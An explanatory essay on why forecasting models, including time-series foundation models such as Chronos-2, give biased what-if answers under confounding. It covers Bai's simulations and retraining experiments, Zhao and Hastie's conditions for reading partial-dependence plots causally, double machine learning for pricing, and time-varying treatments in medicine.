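Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, illustrate the difference between prediction and intervention with students' grades. Studying longer raises grades, so a teacher can use grades to estimate how long each student studied. But giving a student a few extra points will not change how long she studied.

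In Judea Pearl's causal notation, the forecaster estimates E[Y | X = x], the average outcome when X is observed to equal x. The planner needs E[Y | do(X = x)], the average outcome when someone sets X to x. As x increases, one average can rise while the other falls. For example, doctors give vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, to patients whose pressure is dangerously low, so a forecaster may learn to associate the drug with low pressure. For this reason, Pan and colleagues do not interpret the treatment associations in their hospital data as effects.

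### The bias from a confounder

Suppose a confounder Z influences both the covariate X and the target Y, and

Y = βX + γZ + ε

Here β is the effect of setting X, γ is the effect of Z, and ε is independent noise. Measure all variables from their means, and let g = Cov(Z, X)/Var(X) be the slope of a regression of Z on X. If the forecaster receives X but not Z, the best linear forecast is

βx + γ·(g·x) = (β + γg)·x

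When someone sets X, Z stays the same, so Y changes by only β per unit of X. With β = 1, γ = 1 and g = 0.5, the forecaster predicts a change of 1.5 per unit, but the true effect is 1.

More data would not remove this error, because 1.5 is the right slope for prediction. Bai proves more generally that a forecaster that minimises expected squared error on observational data gives biased what-if answers unless its inputs account for the confounding.

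Even with past values of the confounder Z, a forecast may not show what an intervention would do. A regression on both X and Z can estimate β and γ correctly, but the forecast also needs the future value of Z. If the forecaster infers that value from the planned X, raising X by one unit raises its estimate of Z by g, and the response is again β + γg. In the shop example, entering a higher price would raise the forecaster's estimate of customer numbers, because the manager used to raise prices when she expected more customers.

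### A changing bias and a constant effect

The size of g depends on how people choose the covariate. Suppose the manager sets the price equal to expected demand, which has variance 1, plus a random amount with variance v. Then g = 1/(1 + v). The table shows the reported effect in the example above and in a shop where a one-unit increase in price lowers sales by 1 and a one-unit increase in expected demand raises them by 2.

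| How the manager sets the price | g | Reported effect, true effect +1 | Reported price effect in the shop, true effect −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows demand closely (v = 0.25) | 0.80 | 1.80 | +0.60 |
| Follows demand loosely (v = 1) | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
| Experiments a lot (v = 3) | 0.25 | 1.25 | −0.50 |
| Ignores demand | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

If the manager sets prices to follow demand closely one year and experiments a lot the next, the reported price effect goes from +0.6 to −0.5, although customers respond to prices as before. A statistical test would correctly detect a change in the association between price and sales. A model that still relies on the old association may also make worse ordinary forecasts.

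### Four foundation models, two kinds of history

Bai tested whether foundation models make this error by simulating two kinds of history, each 512 steps long. In the "confounded" histories, a confounder Z influences both X and Y. In the "randomised" histories, Bai removed Z's influence on X and left the rest of the system unchanged. The forecaster then predicts Y with and without a one-standard-deviation increase in the future values of X.

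The confounding gap is the immediate effect estimated from confounded histories minus the one estimated from randomised histories. In the linear example above, it would be 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. A model that ignores X, such as TimesFM-2.5 without its covariate layer, has a gap of zero, so a zero gap alone does not show that a model estimates the effect correctly.

Bai fixed the experimental settings and the criteria for judging the results before running any foundation model. The first two result columns below divide each model's gap by the gap that least squares would produce, so a value of 1.64 means the model's gap is about 0.82 where least squares would give 0.5. The last column shows how much of the gap remains when the model also receives the confounder's future values. Least squares needs those values to remove the bias completely.

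| Model | Confounder hidden | Only its past supplied | Gap remaining with its future supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Chronos-2 | 1.64 | 1.78 | 58% |
| TiRex-2 | 1.34 | 1.56 | 107% |
| TabPFN-TS | 1.00 | does not use past-only covariates | 89% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1.26 | 1.62 | 88% |

Bai tested Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 on 16 combinations of confounding strengths and the other two models on nine. Some values were higher than the preregistered categories allowed for, so Bai's formal verdict for those cases is "unclassified".

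The models' gaps exceed that of least squares partly because of timing. Least squares estimates the immediate effect, which then builds up as each forecast feeds into the next. When only the confounder's past was available, the least-squares gap grew from 0.33 at the first step to 0.65. Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 were close to the long-run association from the start, with gaps of 0.6 to 0.8 at the first step and 0.85 to 0.9 afterwards. They therefore look worse relative to least squares at the first step than over the rest of the horizon.

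A longer history helped only a little. When Chronos-2 was given the confounder's past values, its average gap fell from 0.98 with 512 steps of history to 0.85 with 2,048 steps.

Bai also set the true effect of X to zero. When the models were given the confounder's past values, the estimated effect was 0.47 for Chronos-2, 0.48 for TiRex-2 and 0.72 for TimesFM-2.5, compared with 0.42 for least squares. Adding the confounder's future values reduced the three models' estimates to 0.16, 0.31 and 0.31 respectively, but the estimate for TabPFN-TS was still 0.44. When X had been varied at random in the history, the estimates for all four models were about zero. A forecaster that is right about a control someone varied at random can therefore still be badly wrong about one that managers adjusted in response to demand.

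Ashok and colleagues set the covariates themselves in their benchmark's histories, so a high score there does not show that a model can handle confounding. The size of a model's response does not reveal a failure to handle confounding either, because the same models responded too weakly to inputs in Won's simulated machines and too strongly after Bai's confounded histories.

### Could the models have known?

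Sometimes the history does not contain enough information to identify the effect. Suppose Y equals βX + γZ plus noise, and X equals Z plus noise, where Z and the noise in X each have variance 1. The slope of Y on X is 1.5 both when β = 1 and γ = 1 and when β = 0 and γ = 3. If the noise in Y has variance 6.25 in the first system and 2.25 in the second, the variance of Y is also the same. If all the variables are normally distributed, no method can distinguish the two systems using only data on X and Y.

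Bai built pairs of this kind. When the models also received Z, including its future values, least squares recovered the full difference between the two true effects. Chronos-2 recovered 75% of it and TiRex-2 recovered 34%, so neither made full use of Z.

With randomised histories, TiRex-2 estimated a true effect of 1 as 0.97, but its estimate fell to 0.63 when the confounder's future values were added to its inputs. It appears to have given the confounder too much weight and the control too little. Adding a relevant covariate can therefore make the estimated effect less accurate, even when there is no confounding to remove.

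Bai trained linear models, called probes, on the networks' internal activations to find out what the networks represent. One probe on Chronos-2's activations distinguished confounded histories from randomised ones 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another explained 71% of the variation in the true effect after confounded histories and 80% after randomised ones. The results for TiRex-2 were similar.

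Bai concludes that the networks contain the information needed for a correct answer but do not use it. For simulated series of this kind, the probes support the claim that the networks contain the information. However, the probes were trained on examples labelled with the true effect, which a forecaster never receives. Simple regression statistics computed from the raw series did even better than the probes, so the activations may just preserve the input data well.

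### Physical systems with known effects

Bai found weak responses on two physical systems, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel. In the wind tunnel, X was the load at the intake, Z the load at the exhaust and Y the air pressure. The controls followed random walks, so X and Z were often correlated by chance within a window of 576 steps. These correlations act like confounding in a single window, but a regression on all the data can still estimate the true effect.

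The foundation models did not follow the chance correlations the way least squares did when it had only the confounder's past. They responded too weakly, but this was a safer error than the one least squares made. In that case, Chronos-2's root mean squared error was 11.3, compared with 34.8 for least squares, for a true effect of 16.4.

The excessive responses in the simulations may therefore not occur in every real system. But chance correlations that vary from window to window provide limited evidence about what happens when a company follows the same pricing rule for years.

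Most companies do not have randomised data for such a test. Bai also tried the method on readings from an electricity transformer, where least squares gave an effect of −0.25 and Chronos-2 gave +0.08. The amount of confounding hardly varied in these data, so the test could not validate either estimate. In such cases, Bai recommends running an experiment or relying on simulated tests.

### Retraining on randomised series

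Training on data without confounding can change a model's what-if forecasts. Bai retrained Chronos-2 for 5 to 8 minutes on 3,000 simulated series in which X was independent of Z. This reduced the confounding gap by 78% when the model was given the confounder's past values and by 82% when it was also given the future values.

The training series had to include cases where X had no effect or a negative one. A version trained only on positive effects estimated an effect of 0.24 when the true effect was zero, even with randomised histories.

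The first successful version made ordinary forecasts worse. On 200 hourly series from the M4 competition, its scaled error rose by an average of 47% and a median of 10%. Mixing in artificial series like those used to pretrain the original Chronos cut the average increase to 10% without weakening the gap reduction.

Bai then used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged. Over three training runs, this reduced the gap by 52% with the confounder's past and 61% with its future. The average forecast error rose by 1.4%. These results met the preregistered target of at least a 50% reduction in the gap and at most a 5% increase in error. Bai had tried many other versions first, so the repeated runs are better evidence than the single best result.

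The low-rank version still gives biased estimates. With a true effect of 1 and the confounder's past supplied, it lowered the estimate after confounded histories from 1.72 to 1.46, close to the 1.42 from least squares. When the true effect was zero, its estimate was 0.41. The low-rank version removed most of the excess over least squares but kept the confounding bias that least squares also has.

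Full retraining reduced the gap more but worked poorly when the effect and the confounding had opposite signs, as they do for the shop's price. With a true effect of −1, it reduced the gap by only 15% when the model was given the confounder's past values. In the light tunnel, the fully retrained model's response was 1.6 to 2.1 times the true effect.

### When does a black-box effect have a causal reading?

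The partial-dependence curve from the fourth section averages a model's forecasts over the observed values of the other inputs. Zhao and Hastie point out that Pearl's back-door adjustment, a formula for estimating causal effects from observational data, has the same form:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = average over z of E[Y | X = x, Z = z]

In the linear example, a forecaster that receives Z and learns the correct relation predicts βx + γz. Averaging over z leaves a curve with slope β, the true effect.

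Zhao and Hastie give three requirements for a causal reading. The model must predict well, so that it is likely to be close to the true relation. The analyst must know enough about the causal structure to choose the right variables to average over. They also need a suitable plot, such as a partial-dependence curve or the individual curves that it averages.

The second requirement is the hardest to meet. The other inputs must account for every common cause of X and Y, and X must not influence any of them. The shop could record the demand forecast that the manager uses to set prices and include it as a covariate. If she has no other information about demand, this would account for this source of confounding.

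Website visits would be a poor choice for the same adjustment because they partly result from the price. Suppose a one-unit price increase directly lowers sales by 0.6 and also puts off visitors, which lowers sales by another 0.4. The total effect is −1, but a what-if response that holds visits fixed gives −0.6. Zhao and Hastie found a similar difference in Boston housing data. Houses farther from employment centres tended to cost more, but a random forest predicted higher prices closer to the centres when other attributes, such as crime, were held fixed.

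Including yesterday's target in the regression can also bias the estimated effect of X, even when X is set at random. For example, yesterday's sales depend on both yesterday's price and hidden demand. If the price changes slowly, today's price and yesterday's sales together give some information about that demand. The regression then attributes part of the demand effect to the price. In Bai's randomised histories with a hidden confounder, this lowered the least-squares estimate to 0.92, from a true value of 1.

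X must also vary enough among otherwise similar cases. If the manager always charges the same price at a given level of expected demand, the data cannot separate the effects of price and demand. A flexible model will still produce a curve, but the curve's shape will depend on how the model extrapolates.

A model that predicts accurately can still be wrong about the effect of an intervention. On DoTime, a set of simulated systems with known effects, Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 predicted the target more accurately than the other methods that had no access to the true answers. But they got the direction of the effect right only 68% and 67% of the time, compared with 77% for an unadjusted regression.

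A causal structure learned from data still depends on assumptions. In *From Causal Discovery to Dynamic Causal Inference in Neural Time Series*, Zaytsev, Kuskova and Coppedge (2026) first learn a network of links between variables, then estimate how the strength of each link changes over time. They keep a link if removing it makes forecasts worse. They acknowledge that these links are predictive relations, not identified causal effects. A hidden event that affects one variable this month and another next month could produce such a link even if neither variable affects the other.

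Zhao and Hastie therefore recommend using partial-dependence plots to suggest causal hypotheses and testing those hypotheses with a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

### Double machine learning for prices

Double machine learning uses flexible models to adjust for confounders, then estimates the effect of the covariate from what they leave unexplained. For a discount d, demand q and other recorded variables z, it works as follows:

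1. Predict demand from z, without using the discount.
2. Predict the discount from z.
3. Subtract each prediction from the actual value.
4. Estimate how the remaining variation in demand depends on the remaining variation in the discount.

In the linear example, X equals Z plus a random amount r, and Y = X + Z + ε. The best prediction of X from Z is Z, which leaves a residual of r. The best prediction of Y from Z is 2Z, which leaves a residual of r + ε. Regressing r + ε on r gives the correct effect of 1 instead of 1.5.

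The method fails if z leaves out an important confounder. It also becomes imprecise if z predicts the discount almost perfectly, because little variation in the discount remains. To avoid overfitting, analysts usually train the prediction models on one part of the data and calculate the remaining variation on another.

Goldman and Quistorff (2018), in *Pricing Engine*, made the approach available in a Microsoft software package that also produces forecasts for different treatment plans. Schultz, Stephan and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Forecasting for Pricing*, combined it with transformers at the online fashion retailer Zalando. Their forecast is

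q̂ = q̃·[(1 − d)/(1 − d̃)]^ψ(z)

where q̃ and d̃ are the predicted demand and discount, d is the planned discount, and ψ(z) is the price elasticity. Suppose the models predict sales of 100 at a 20% discount and an elasticity of −2. For a planned discount of 40%, the forecast is 100·(0.6/0.8)⁻² = 178.

The design forces the elasticity to be negative, so a negative estimate is not evidence that lower prices increase sales. Schultz and colleagues say they do not assume they have adjusted for every confounder. They aim to improve forecasts under new prices and do not claim an unbiased estimate of the effect.

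The first test simulated about 4,500 products with a linear price effect instead of an elasticity, and a pricing rule that gave larger discounts when seasonal demand was low. The average error in the estimated effect was 25.0 for the causal forecaster and 45.8 for an ordinary transformer. Without the model that predicts discounts, the causal forecaster's error rose to 89.1, so adjusting only demand was worse than making no causal adjustment.

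They then tested forecasts for Cyber Week, when Zalando offers unusually large discounts. In one version, they removed earlier Cyber Weeks and the weeks around them from the training data. The table gives the demand error, which gives more weight to expensive products.

| Year | Causal forecaster, weeks removed | Transformer, weeks removed | Causal forecaster, weeks included | Transformer, weeks included |
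|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 63.6 | 63.2 | 61.9 | 57.3 |
| 2020 | 65.9 | 88.1 | 62.5 | 57.4 |
| 2022 | 61.5 | 80.0 | 60.0 | 54.7 |

When the large discounts were unlike those in the training data, the causal forecaster did much better than the ordinary transformer in two of the three years. It did worse in every year when the training data included similar sales. A retailer that rarely changes its pricing policy might therefore prefer the ordinary transformer for routine forecasts.

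This test measures how well each model predicted sales during Cyber Week. It does not directly measure the effect of the discounts, because nobody observed the same week without them. Advertising and the event itself may also have increased demand.

Product descriptions and photographs can help estimate the effect of price when ordinary data omit quality or branding. *Adventures in Demand Analysis Using AI* (2025) combines them with double machine learning and finds that price elasticity differs strongly between products. The data cover about 9,600 toy cars on Amazon, according to Georgarakos's (2026) discussion at a European Central Bank conference. The study uses sales ranks as a proxy for quantities sold, so its elasticity estimates depend on how well ranks reflect sales.

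### Treatments that respond to earlier outcomes

A sequence of decisions creates a further problem, because the same variable can be a confounder for one decision and a result of an earlier one. For example, a doctor gives a drug because a patient's blood pressure is low, the drug changes the pressure, and the new pressure influences the next dose. An analysis that ignores the new pressure leaves the effect of the next dose confounded, while one that holds it fixed removes the part of the previous dose's effect that acts through blood pressure.

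*CAETC* (2026) describes the quantity of interest as a potential outcome, meaning the outcome a patient would have under a given sequence of treatments. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) reviews several ways to estimate it.

**Inverse probability weighting** gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their condition. If a patient had a 20% chance of receiving the treatment they got, they count 1/0.2 = 5 times. After three such decisions, the weight is 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, so a few patients can dominate the estimate.

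The g-formula predicts step by step how the patient's condition would develop under the planned treatments. It lets blood pressure respond to each dose instead of holding it fixed. Errors in the predicted condition can build up over successive steps.

**Balanced representations** are summaries of a patient's history that a network is trained to produce without revealing which treatment the doctor chose. They are meant to make treated and untreated patients comparable, but they may also lose information that matters for the outcome.

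*DeepBlip* (2025) uses neural networks to estimate the separate effect of treatment at each step, adjusting for confounders that change over time. The paper reports that the method was effective in experiments on medical datasets, including at longer horizons.

Standard versions of these methods need records of every important reason for each treatment decision, and enough similar patients who received different treatments. Researchers also have to train them on each system, as Ashok and colleagues note of forecasters for time-varying treatments, whereas a foundation model can forecast a new series immediately. Researchers can record every reason for a decision in a simulation because they wrote the rule that assigns the treatments, but a doctor may act on something missing from the records, and researchers cannot rule that out from the data alone.
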